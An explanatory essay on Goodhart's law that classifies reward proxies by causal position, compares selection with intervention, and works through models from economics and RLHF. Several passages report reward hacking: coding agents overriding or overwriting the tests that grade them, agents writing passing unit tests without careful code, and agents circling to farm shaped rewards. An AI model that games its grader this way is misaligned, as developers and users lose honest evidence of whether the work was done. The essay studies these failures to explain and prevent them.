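# Which reward proxies survive optimization, by causal position

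## What is a proxy's causal position, and what is optimization pressure?

A reward proxy is a measurable quantity that someone rewards or maximizes in place of an outcome that is harder to measure. Schools use exam marks as a proxy for learning. Central banks have set policy by the money supply because it used to track inflation, and AI developers train chatbots on scores that stand in for what people want from an answer. This works while the proxy and the outcome move together, but it often stops working once someone optimizes the proxy hard. Economists named this failure Goodhart's law, and AI researchers adopted the name. A proxy's causal position describes whether it helps cause the outcome, results from it, or merely shares a cause with it.

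### Three proxies for one job

Suppose the owner of a plumbing firm wants repairs done well. The goal, G, is the quality of the repairs. The owner can't inspect every pipe, so she looks for a proxy, M, in the firm's records and finds three candidates. Hours of relevant practice are a cause proxy, because practice makes repairs better. The customer's rating is an effect proxy, because a good repair tends to produce a good rating. The plumber's school grade is a common-cause proxy, because the diligence that earned the grade also makes the plumber's work more careful, though the grade itself has no effect on the repairs.

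A causal graph draws each variable as a node and each direct influence as an arrow. The graph here has four arrows: practice → quality, quality → rating, diligence → quality, and diligence → grade. Correlations in past data do not reveal these arrows. Suppose every variable is on a standard scale, and practice and diligence are unrelated. One unit of practice adds 0.5 to quality, and one unit of quality adds 0.5 to the rating. One unit of diligence adds 0.625 to quality and 0.8 to the grade, and the rest is noise. Practice and the rating then each correlate with quality at 0.5. The grade correlates with quality at 0.625 × 0.8, which is also 0.5, so all three look like equally good proxies in the owner's spreadsheet.

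The effect of optimizing a proxy depends on the levers, meaning anything the optimizer (a person, a firm or a training algorithm) can change, directly or through its actions. The owner can pay for training, or offer a discount to customers who leave five stars. The discount raises the rating without improving the repairs. A route by which a lever raises the proxy without raising the goal is called a bypass. A bottleneck is a variable through which every path from the levers to the goal must pass. If the training budget were the owner's only lever, and training improved repairs only by adding practice, practice would be a bottleneck. The effect also depends on whether the owner picks plumbers who already have high scores or acts to raise the scores of current plumbers.

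### Rewards for machines, and how to measure the pressure on them

In reinforcement learning, a program called the policy produces an action or a text, a scoring procedure returns a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In chess, the number can record a win. Nobody has such a number for a helpful answer, so developers build one. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences among answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they optimize the language model against the reward model's scores. Lambert calls this signal "at best a proxy objective". Human approval is an effect of an answer's quality, but also of its tone and length, so a reward model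 is roughly a learned copy of an effect proxy.

Optimization pressure is how far the optimizer moves from the ordinary distribution of outputs to raise the proxy. The easiest example to picture is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from a model, scores them with the proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score. A larger n means more pressure. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used values of n up to 60,000 in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

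A more general yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy π and the starting policy π₀:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log π(x) − log π₀(x)], with x drawn from π

To estimate the KL divergence, one samples answers from the new policy, divides each answer's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The result is zero if the policy hasn't changed. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives as an upper bound. By this formula, 10 samples give about 1.4 nats (units of natural logarithm), 1,000 give 5.9, and 60,000 give 10, so the last sixtyfold increase in sampling adds only about four nats.

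In reinforcement learning, the most convenient measure of optimization pressure is the amount of training. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports runs of 500 training steps, with the model tested every 25 steps. *Countdown-Code* (2026) uses a coarser scale with three points: the base model, the model after fine-tuning on examples, and the model after reinforcement learning. Its training environment let models override the test that graded them. The researchers then gave the models HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and counted reward hacking, defined as obtaining a high proxy reward without achieving the goal. For one model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the rate rose from 0.04 at the start to 0.41 at the end. This increase reflects how far the habit carried over to new problems as well as how much optimization pressure the training applied.

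These scales do not convert into one another, so "more pressure" has a clear meaning only within one method. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain, and they warn against using KL to compare the two. A policy can change a lot in ways unrelated to the reward, and a tiny, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour a great deal.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that, under best-of-n and some related methods, the average true reward changes direction at most once as optimization pressure increases. It can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. When it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold, beyond which more pressure still raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

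### Goodhart's sentence and the slogan that replaced it

Charles Goodhart was an economist at the Bank of England when he stated Goodhart's law, which says that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), in a bibliography of its conference volumes, traces the law's first mention to his paper "Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience", from a July 1975 conference in Sydney.

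Goodhart was thinking of the relationship between the money supply and national income. In the early 1970s central banks began to target the money supply to control inflation, and each tended to choose the measure of money whose relationship with income had so far been steadiest. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. An oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of that, but in *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account, Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed worst for the measures the banks had targeted. He calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. He does suggest that it works because a new target gives the people under control a reason to change their behaviour, and gives the authorities a reason to make the target look met.

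Most people now know Goodhart's law as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a ..." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote that sentence in 1997 in *'Improving ratings'*, an article on audit in British universities. McIntyre (2000) describes it as a restatement of Goodhart that follows Keith Hoskin, who had written on the history of accountability.

The slogan is catchier than Goodhart's sentence, but it leaves out that Goodhart was describing a regularity between two quantities, and that the link between them breaks. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, points out that a thermostat both measures and targets the temperature of a room, and the temperature remains a good measure. The number of smallpox infections likewise remains a good measure for a campaign to eliminate smallpox. In both cases the target is what people care about, or very nearly. Davies concludes that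 targets should aim at the outcome itself. That is sound advice when it is possible, but people use proxies mostly because it isn't, and then they need to know what links the proxy to the outcome. A question-and-answer text from Lancaster University gives an example of a weak link. A government that wants slower population growth restricts the sale of rings, on the theory that rings go with marriages and marriages with children. Couples then marry without rings, or have children without marrying.

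### Garrabrant's four mechanisms

Scott Garrabrant, an AI alignment researcher, argued that "Goodhart's law" covers at least four different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant later set them out more formally in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018). Height as a proxy for basketball skill can illustrate all four.

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for whatever separates the proxy from the goal. The tallest player in a league is probably good and is seldom the best.
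- Extremal: at extreme values the proxy enters territory where the old relationship no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 2.72 metres, needed leg braces to walk.
- Causal: someone raises the proxy by a route that does not run through the goal. A team in high heels is taller and plays worse.
- Adversarial: other agents, with aims of their own, exploit the choice of proxy. Young players who know that scouts like height add a few inches to their listed measurements.

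Only the causal mechanism depends by definition on the arrows. Manheim and Garrabrant note that the regressional and extremal mechanisms arise whatever the causal structure, so a proxy in the best possible causal position can still mislead. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) add that the four mechanisms tend to appear in order as optimization grows stronger, with regressional first, then causal, extremal and adversarial. They offer this as a rough rule and give no measurements to support it.

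The categories are also harder to tell apart in practice than in the basketball example. Gao and colleagues use the length of a chatbot's answers to illustrate two of them, and in both cases the chatbot ends up rambling. Longer answers may have been better across the range in the reward model's training data but stop being better beyond it, which would be extremal. Or informative answers may tend to be both long and good, without the length itself making them better, which would be causal.

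Garrabrant could not think of a good AI example of the causal kind when he first drew up the list, but coding agents have since provided one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes unit tests (small programs that check other programs) as "a symptom of good code, not a cause of it". Careful programmers write both tests and correct code, but an agent told to add tests can produce passing ones without being careful.

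### Parents, siblings and children

Justin Shovelain and Jeremy Gillen classify proxies by their causal relation to the true goal. Their diagram places the goal, labelled Value, at the centre of four proxies. The parent is a cause of Value, the child is an effect of it, and the sibling shares a parent with it. These are the cause, effect and common-cause proxies in the plumbing firm example. The fourth, the disconnected proxy, has no meaningful causal link to Value. Their example is the number of pirates, which has fallen over the past two centuries as the world's average temperature has risen, though there is no reason to expect that more pirates would cool the planet.

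Money is a parent proxy for happiness, meaning that it is one of the causes of happiness. Pursuing money makes people happier up to a point. Then the benefit levels off, and a person who keeps chasing money gives up free time and friendships, which also cause happiness.

An example of a child proxy is a water test that covers a short list of common contaminants. The test misleads when the water contains a contaminant that is not on the list. It misleads more reliably if the optimizer chooses the list, because the optimizer can then pick chemicals that are unlikely to be in the water. This is a simple case of tampering with the measurement.

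An employment test is a sibling, because passing it and doing the job well both come from having the right skills. A leak of the questions is a bypass in the sense above, because knowing them in advance becomes a second cause of passing and lets candidates pass without the skills.

The examples suggest that proxies in different positions fail differently. More money increased happiness somewhat before it stopped helping, whereas a leaked test paper doesn't improve anyone's work even the first time it is used. But Shovelain and Gillen chose these examples as illustrations, and the diagram comes with no theorem about which positions are safe. They planned two more pieces, on actions that change the causal structure and on what happens when the optimizer has the structure wrong, but never published them. Gillen later explained that he hadn't felt he understood the material well enough to write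 it up, and had then become too busy.

Their more detailed version of the diagram adds time. Each variable has a separate node for every moment, and the goal that an optimizer can affect always lies in the future. Whether a variable is a cause or an effect therefore depends on the goal and its date. For example, a plumber's rating is an effect of this year's repairs, but it may also help cause next year's by bringing in customers and therefore practice.

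The plumbing firm's spreadsheet shows none of this, because practice, ratings and grades all correlate with quality at 0.5. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) makes the general point that a positive correlation between M and G in some reference data does not imply that the policy with the highest expected M also has the highest expected G. This does not mean that every proxy becomes harmful under optimization pressure. To decide which column to base bonuses on, the owner still needs to know which of the three equally correlated proxies can be optimized.

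## Does it matter whether optimization selects or intervenes?

The owner of the plumbing firm can use a proxy in two ways. She can select, by hiring the applicants with the highest scores. This means choosing among existing cases without changing what produced their scores. Or she can intervene, by trying to raise the scores of the plumbers she already employs. The simplest intervention is written do(M = m), which means setting M to the value m from outside and so cutting it off from its usual causes. If two proxies have the same statistical relationship with the goal, selection works equally well on both, whatever their causal positions, but intervention can work on one and fail completely on the other.

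### Three models with one correlation

Suppose a goal G and a proxy M each have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. At least three causal models fit this description. In each, e is independent, normally distributed noise with the same mean and standard deviation.

- Cause proxy: G = 0.8M + 0.6e
- Effect proxy: M = 0.8G + 0.6e
- Common-cause proxy: G = 0.894X + 0.447e₁ and M = 0.894X + 0.447e₂, where X is a third standardized variable

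The odd-looking 0.894 is the square root of 0.8, so the two arrows out of X multiply to give the right correlation.

Suppose the optimizer selects cases with M = 2. For standardized normal variables, the average G among cases with a given M is the correlation times M, which here is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. This result doesn't depend on the causal arrows, because all three models produce the same joint distribution of M and G. For the same reason, no amount of data on those two variables alone could distinguish the models.

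Suppose the optimizer sets M to 2 instead. In the cause model, the equation for G still holds, and G again averages 1.6. In the effect model, do(M = 2) replaces the equation for M with the number 2. G doesn't depend on M, so its average stays at 0. G's average also stays at 0 in the common-cause model, because X still determines G and the intervention doesn't change X.

Effect and common-cause proxies failed here because the lever acted on M directly, but they can work under intervention when the lever acts on a cause of M instead. Suppose the only lever in the effect model acts on G, as when better tools improve the repairs and customers notice. Each unit of G adds 0.8 to M, so raising M to an average of 2 requires a G of 2.5. Selection gives a G of only 1.6 because some of the high scores it finds are due to luck, whereas this intervention raises scores only by improving the repairs. If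 the only lever in the common-cause model acts on X, raising X to 2.24 brings both M and G to an average of 2.

The table gives the average G for each way of bringing M to 2.

| How M reaches 2 | Cause proxy | Effect proxy | Common-cause proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select cases with M = 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Set M to 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Raise G until M averages 2 | M does not respond | 2.5 | M does not respond |
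| Raise X until M averages 2 | no X in the model | no X in the model | 2.0 |

The 2.0 in the last row depends on an even split between the two arrows out of X. If X determined G completely and M only partly, the figure would be 2.5, and in the reverse case it would be 1.6.

### A no-bypass condition for each position

These results give a condition under which each kind of proxy can be pushed. ΔM and ΔG are the average changes that a lever produces in the proxy and the goal.

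For a cause proxy, ΔG = 0.8ΔM + side, where "side" is the lever's effect on the goal by routes that avoid the proxy. The proxy is safe to raise if the side effects are too small to cancel the gain. Overtime adds to a plumber's hours of practice, but it also makes the plumber tired, and the record of hours doesn't show the tiredness. If the proxy is a bottleneck, there can be no side effects.

For an effect proxy, ΔM = 0.8ΔG + direct, where "direct" is the lever's effect on the proxy M that doesn't go through the goal G. The proxy is safe if the direct term is zero, meaning that every path from the levers to the proxy passes through the goal. Side effects on the goal don't make the proxy misleading, because M responds to the total change in G, whatever caused it. For example, tired plumbers do worse repairs and their ratings fall, so an effect proxy can reveal damage that a cause proxy misses.

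A common-cause proxy needs both conditions to hold. The levers must reach M only through X, and they must not harm G by some other route. It can therefore fail in two ways, while each of the other proxies can fail in one, although in a particular firm or training run that one failure may be much worse than the common-cause proxy's two.

These conclusions are about averages, and they assume that the slopes are positive and constant and that the causal arrows don't change during optimization. They can fail when a slope isn't constant, as with a pass mark. Suppose a plumber's repairs always score 40 out of 100 for quality, and an inspector passes anything above 50. A riskier method produces repairs that score 55 three times in ten and 20 the rest of the time. Switching to it raises the pass rate from 0 to 30%, but lowers average quality from 40 to 30.5. The causal graph has no bypass, since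 the inspector sees only the quality of the repair, and a better repair never does worse on the inspection. The pass rate is still a misleading proxy, because it doesn't depend on how far below the pass mark the failed repairs score.

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes a related problem with pay. If a worker earns a bonus for reaching a yearly total, the incentive to work disappears once the worker reaches it. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before. They produced steady growth by shifting shipment dates and paying for services in advance.

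### Several levers at once

Real optimizers usually have good levers and bad ones, and nobody tells them which is which. Suppose there are two. Each unit of effort on the real lever, r, adds 1 to both the goal and the proxy. Each unit on the bypass, s, adds k to the proxy and subtracts c from the goal. Then

ΔM = r + ks and ΔG = r − cs

Effort is limited, so let r² + s² = 1. The squares mean that piling all the effort onto one lever gets steadily more expensive. An optimizer that cares only about M divides its effort in proportion to what each lever adds to M, which gives r = 1/√(1 + k²) and s = k/√(1 + k²). Substituting these into the equation for the goal gives

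ΔG = (1 − ck)/√(1 + k²)

If a bypass raises the proxy three times as effectively as real work and does no harm (k = 3, c = 0), the proxy rises by 3.16 and the goal by 0.32. Putting all the effort into the real lever would have raised the goal by 1, so the bypass wastes about two thirds of the possible gain. If each unit of the bypass also lowers the goal by half a unit (c = 0.5), the proxy still rises by 3.16 but the goal falls by 0.16.

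The sign depends on whether ck is less than 1. The goal starts to fall when the bypass does more than a third of a unit of harm per unit of use if k = 3, or more than a tenth if k = 10. A very effective bypass is therefore dangerous even when each unit of use does little damage, because the optimizer uses so much of it.

Economists reached the same result while studying pay. Gibbons presents a model in which a worker chooses between two actions. The pair f = (f₁, f₂) gives what a unit of each action adds to the worker's real contribution, and h = (h₁, h₂) gives what it adds to measured performance. In the lever example, f is (1, −c) and h is (1, k). A worker with a bonus on measured performance supplies the actions in the proportions of h, while the firm would prefer the proportions of f. The economist George Baker measured this distortion by the angle θ between f and h, drawn as arrows.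 In the lever example, the change in the goal equals the length of f times cos θ, so the goal falls when the angle is above 90 degrees. The angle is 72 degrees for the harmless bypass and 98 degrees for the harmful one.

The best bonus also depends on the angle. In Gibbons's version, the worker's cost of effort is half the sum of the squared efforts, and the best bonus per unit of measured performance is the length of f divided by the length of h, times cos θ. For the harmless bypass that is 0.1, and even with that bonus the firm gets only a tenth of the surplus it could get by paying for the real contribution. For the harmful bypass the formula gives −0.05, so a firm that can't pay people to score badly should pay no bonus on this measure.

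Baker used the model to argue that a high correlation with what the firm wants does not make a performance measure good. Gibbons illustrates this with a division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price. The business cycle moves both, so they may correlate well, but earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones. A manager whose pay depends on earnings will neglect the long run however high the correlation is, because much of it comes from a common cause that the manager cannot affect.

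Some real cases fit the formula quite closely. *From Incentives to Control to Adaptation* (Gibbons, Baker and Murphy, 2022) treats gaming as an action that raises the measure and adds nothing to the firm's value, which is the case c = 0. Its example is Wells Fargo, where aggressive sales targets led to two million fake customer accounts by late 2016. The bank agreed to pay $185 million over its sales tactics, so c was presumably above zero. *Performance Measurement in Multi-Task Agencies* (Thiele, 2007) recounts how AT&T rewarded software engineers for the number of lines they wrote and got programs that were longer than necessary. But incentives sometimes work as intended. Gibbons cites a firm that switched its windshield installers from salaries to piece rates, and output went up. The job is narrow and easy to monitor, so the two arrows probably lay close together.

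One weakness of the angle is that it treats all actions as equally hard. *When is it foolish to reward for A while benefiting from B* (2008) proves that a perfectly aligned measure is sure to beat an equally responsive misaligned one only if all tasks are equally difficult and have no spill-overs. The limit r² + s² = 1 contains the same assumption. If the bypass is harder to use, the limit might become r² + 3s² = 1. Maximizing M, with k = 3 and c = 0.5 as before, then changes the goal by +0.25 instead of −0.16, although the causal graph is the same. Locks, audits and penalties can work this way, by making a bypass harder to use without removing it.

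### More pressure, same sign

In the linear case, more optimization pressure cannot turn a good proxy into a bad one. Doubling the optimizer's effort doubles both ΔM and ΔG, because the optimizer divides its effort in the same proportions. A proxy therefore helps at any level of effort if ck is below 1 and does harm at any level if ck is above 1.

A goal that rises and then falls therefore needs something nonlinear, such as diminishing returns or a boundary. Suppose the bypass lowers the goal by only 0.2 per unit, still with k = 3, so that ck is 0.6 and the proxy starts out safe. Suppose also that the real lever has a limit at r = 1, because a plumber can learn only so much. At first both levers rise together and the goal improves. When r reaches its limit, s has reached 3, the goal is up by 0.4 and the proxy by 10. All further effort goes into the bypass. By the time the proxy is up by 16,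 the goal is back where it started, and it keeps falling after that. Diminishing returns on the real lever would produce the same kind of curve with a gentler turn.

Gao and colleagues make a similar argument about reward models. They used a large reward model in place of human judgement to supply the "true" score, and optimized a smaller proxy model. The true score first rose and then fell. If the proxy had been the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, the true score would have kept rising, only by less than the proxy score. They concluded that something other than such noise caused the fall. Their best guess was the extremal mechanism, in which optimization produces answers outside the range the proxy was trained on.

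Stopping early helps when optimizing a proxy improves the goal before making it worse. It helps much less when optimization makes the goal worse from the start, since gentle optimization then does a small amount of harm instead of a large one. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks*, a follow-up to his paper with Garrabrant, David Manheim similarly suggests that caution seems less able to prevent causal failures than regressional or extremal ones. His example is a campaign to protect crops by killing the birds that eat them. The birds also eat other pests, so killing them changes the system that the original reasoning described.

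### Three places to intervene

Manheim and Garrabrant divide causal Goodhart into three cases, according to which variable the optimizer takes hold of.

The optimizer may intervene on a shared cause of the goal and the metric. In one example, a teacher's students take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skill, this changes one of the reasons the same students do well on both tests, and probably lowers the correlation. In the common-cause model above, setting X to 2.24 for everyone works, in that it raises the average of both M and G to 2. But it also cuts their correlation from 0.8 to zero, so M is no longer useful for picking out the better cases.

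The optimizer may instead intervene on an intermediary, a variable on the path from the goal to the metric. For example, a good repair pleases the customer, who then gives the plumber five stars. A plumber can also please the customer by bringing cake, which raises the rating without improving the repair. If every plumber brings enough cake, the ratings stop depending on the repairs at all.

The optimizer may instead manipulate the metric itself, like a teacher who alters the grades. Manheim and Garrabrant define this as setting the metric without affecting any other variable. That definition excludes cause proxies, because setting a cause proxy affects the goal.

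Manheim and Garrabrant count all three as Goodhart effects because they ask whether the statistical relationship between goal and metric survives. Someone who asks whether the goal improves will judge the shared-cause case differently, since the goal does improve there. Both questions are reasonable, but they call for different responses. After a shared-cause intervention, the owner should be pleased with the results and look for a new metric, whereas after the cake she has no good results.

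Even a regulator who understands the system perfectly can break the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine someone who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. Although the model may be exactly right, building enough windmills in one area will slow the wind.

### Garrabrant's sampling test

Garrabrant's original list of four mechanisms included a test for distinguishing the causal one from the others. Causal Goodhart goes away if one only samples cases that happen to have a high proxy value, without intervening to raise it. Choosing between finished algorithms by their results on test problems avoids causal Goodhart because the choice doesn't affect how well any of them performs. The top row of the table above shows this test's result for the three proxies, which are equally good under selection.

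The same fact limits what some of the mathematics of Goodhart's law can show about causal position. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) represents optimization as keeping only the cases where M exceeds a threshold m, and letting m grow. This is pure selection, and it gives precise results about when the goal keeps rising and when it collapses. But the three models have the same joint distribution, so the results are the same for all of them. Selection can also fail for reasons unrelated to the causal arrows. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that the highest proxy values can go with lower values of the goal if the proxy's error has heavy enough tails.

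Selection can also only choose from the cases in the pool. If the proxy M is normally distributed, the best of 100 cases has an M of about 2.5 on average, and the best of 1,000 has about 3.2. Finding a single case above 6 takes around a billion draws, whereas intervening on M can get there in one step. This limit offers some protection because it keeps selection closer to the range where the correlation has been observed.

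The sampling test requires the correlation to hold in the pool the optimizer samples from. Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a metric and a goal that share a cause the regulator has overlooked. Where that cause is constant, the metric and the goal are uncorrelated, so selecting on the metric achieves nothing. For example, school grades may predict good repairs among all plumbers because some are more diligent than others. If every applicant to this firm is equally diligent, the owner gains nothing by hiring the one with the best grades, even though she has not intervened on anything.

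### Which side are best-of-n and reinforcement learning on?

Best-of-n sampling looks like a clear case of selection because, as Lambert stresses, it does not modify the model. Reinforcement learning does modify it, and each round of training starts from the policy the previous round produced. Gao and colleagues describe best-of-n as a very local search around the starting policy. In their reinforcement learning runs without a KL penalty, KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

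But whether anyone has trained the model is the wrong test. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) describes several efforts to train a policy to imitate best-of-n with one draw instead of n. Such a policy has new weights, but if the imitation is perfect, it produces the same answers as best-of-n with the same probabilities. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* also cites work showing that best-of-n and reinforcement learning with a limit on KL become equivalent in an asymptotic case.

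A better test is what happens to answers that have the same score. With π₀ and π again standing for the starting and optimized policies, both best-of-n and the ideal solution to KL-penalized reinforcement learning have the form

π(x) = π₀(x) × w(M(x))

where the weight w depends only on the answer's proxy score. Two answers with equal scores get equal weight, so among answers with a given M, the average G is exactly what it was before. High-scoring answers become more common, and that is all. This is selection in the sense that matters for the three models, whether a sampler or a training run carries it out.

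Actual reinforcement learning may differ from the ideal. A training algorithm adjusts shared weights in a neural network, so an adjustment that raises the score of one answer changes others as well. One way of raising the score, such as writing at greater length, may be easier to learn than another. Answers with a given score could then be worse than answers with that score were before training. The evidence from Gao and colleagues is fairly reassuring for the setting they studied. When they plotted true score against proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike than they did when plotted against KL. Reinforcement learning began with a larger gap between the two scores but reached a higher peak true score. However, their models only wrote text for a fixed reward model to score and had no access to the scoring process.

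An agent that can act on its surroundings has more ways to influence the metric, so even pure sampling offers limited protection. Suppose a coding agent overwrites the tests that grade it in one run out of a thousand, and that doing so earns a higher score than any honest run. Best-of-10 will pick a run with overwritten tests about 1% of the time, and best-of-1,000 about 63% of the time. The sampler only selects, but some runs in its pool may already contain interventions on the metric, so selection protects only against bypasses that no run in the pool has used.

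Reinforcement learning can make a rare bypass common, because each update makes high-scoring runs more likely and the next batch of runs comes from the updated policy. If every update doubled the odds of overwriting the tests, an agent that began by overwriting them in one run in a thousand would do so in about half its runs after ten updates.

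## When does a proxy that causes the outcome hold up?

Raising a cause proxy also raises the goal, unless the lever's side effects (the "side" term in the lever formula) cancel the gain. For example, LDL cholesterol is a cause of heart attacks, but a drug that lowers it may also affect the body in ways that offset the benefit. Whether a cause proxy holds up therefore depends on which levers the optimizer can use.

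### The nail factory

In *Constructing Goodhart*, AI alignment researcher John Wentworth works through this problem using an old story about Soviet nail factories. Planners wanted nails with economic value but judged the factories by the number they made, and got huge numbers of tiny, useless nails. In Wentworth's simplified causal graph, economic value depends on the number of nails, their size and their strength, so the number is a cause of the value.

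Suppose steel is free and each machine turns 10 kilograms of it into nails every hour. With a mould for 10-gram nails, one machine makes 1,000 nails an hour, worth 2 cents each or $20 in total. A manager told to double the count can buy a second machine, which raises the factory's hourly output to 2,000 nails worth $40. Or the manager can switch to a mould for 5-gram nails. This also gives 2,000 nails, but they are too flimsy for most jobs and sell for half a cent each, so the value drops to $10.

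Wentworth's general criterion is that a cause proxy works if it is a bottleneck between the inputs and the output. The number of nails is a safe proxy for choosing how many machines to run, because another machine affects the value only by adding nails, but it is unsafe for choosing the mould, which also changes the nails' size. The planners could sensibly use the count to decide how many machines to buy, as long as somebody who looks at the nails chooses the mould.

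Even when the proxy is a bottleneck, more of it isn't always better. A country that already has all the nails it needs gains nothing from another nail-making machine. The number, size and strength of the nails together also form a bottleneck, so the planners could reward all three. They would then need to know how much size to give up for a given increase in number.

### Where the harm begins

Optimizing for the number of nails doesn't always do harm, even when the factory can change the size of the mould. Wentworth points out that a mould chosen at random is as likely to be too big as too small. If the factory starts out making nails that are too big to use, a smaller mould gives more nails and better ones.

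He argues that most real systems have already used up such easy gains. If a change improves one of the factory's performance measures and harms none, everyone agrees to it and it soon happens. People argue about the remaining changes because they improve one measure at the expense of another. Economists say that a system in this position is on the Pareto frontier. A factory there can make more nails only by lowering their quality.

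Optimizing the proxy can still improve the goal for a while. A factory making 20-gram nails might produce 500 an hour, worth 3 cents each, for a total of $15. Halving the weight lowers the value of each nail but raises the hourly total to $20. Halving it again lowers the total to $10. A proxy can thus work for years and then fail with no change in the causal graph, because the easy gains have run out. This argument is about what to expect, and its strength depends on how well people had optimized the system before they introduced the proxy.

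In the comments, a reader named Miguel reduced the argument to two numbers, x and y. The goal is to maximize x + y, but y is hard to measure, so the optimizer maximizes only x. Miguel required x² + y² = 2, which is a circle. Wentworth preferred to allow points inside the circle too, because otherwise it isn't clear why anyone would have thought x was a good proxy. Inside the circle, raising x while y stays fixed always raises the total. The table follows an optimizer that starts inside the circle, at x = 0.5 and y = 1, and lowers y only when it can't raise x any other way.

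| x (the proxy) | y | x + y (the goal) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 1.95 |
| 1.4 | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| 1.414 | 0 | 1.414 |

The optimizer reaches the boundary at x = 1, which here is also the best point. Beyond it, each small increase in x reduces y by x/y times as much. That ratio is 1 at the best point and 7 at x = 1.4. Overshooting to x = 1.2 puts the total less than 3% below its best value, but pushing x as far as it will go leaves the goal lower than it was at the start.

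### Rewards that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, but a robot's reward includes only J of them, where J < L. The proof relies on four main assumptions.

- The person's utility U is continuous and rises with every attribute.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. A function C, which also rises with every attribute, measures the resources used, and only states with C ≤ 0 are possible.
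- Each attribute has a floor below which it can't fall.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it mentions, and the robot keeps going until the proxy reaches its highest possible value, or grows without limit.

If the robot's optimization converges, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

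The main theorem gives the condition under which this is a disaster. If the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact (closed and bounded) for every u, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Loosely, the condition means that moving the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. If the condition fails, a robot can fully optimize some incomplete proxy without this guaranteed loss.

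Overoptimization happens only when the trade-off gets worse as it continues, because an attribute becomes less valuable or harder to increase as it grows. If the limit in Miguel's example were the straight line x + y ≤ 2, with no lower bounds on x or y, an optimizer could trade y for x forever and the total would stay at 2.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the theorem with a system that recommends content. The designer's utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which extends the circle example to four dimensions. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 and the other two at about 6.8, for a total of 17.6. The designer rewards only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If the system raises those two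 equally while lowering the other two equally, the total rises to 20 and then falls to 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. Because the attributes can't go below zero here, the total can't fall any further. The theorem's unlimited losses therefore require attributes that can become extremely bad.

The paper proposes two remedies and then combines them. In one, the robot leaves the attributes that the proxy omits unchanged, so any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in utility. This is difficult because the robot would have to avoid affecting many things that nobody has listed for it.

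The other remedy is to update the proxy regularly. The paper defines an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources the increase takes. In the recommender example, the sensitivity is 1 divided by twice the attribute's level, so it starts at 0.25 for revenue and engagement and at 0.07 for diversity and well-being. Rewarding the most sensitive attributes is sure to help at first, as long as the robot doesn't waste resources. The person must then change the proxy or stop the robot before the sensitivity ranking changes, which in this example happens when all four attributes reach 5. The robot must also work slowly enough for the person to react, and must not interfere with the updates.

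In the combined version, the proxy at each update contains the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds everything else constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state. But the person must know which attributes are currently the most and least sensitive, including attributes like community well-being that were left out because they are hard to measure.

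### Paying for steps along the way

Cause proxies are common in reinforcement learning because the outcome often comes too late or too rarely for an agent to learn from it. Designers therefore reward the agent for steps toward the outcome. Researchers call this reward shaping, and two old cases show how it can fail.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting the reward whenever it was heading towards the goal.

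OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players get points for hitting targets along the route, and the researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a player raced. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

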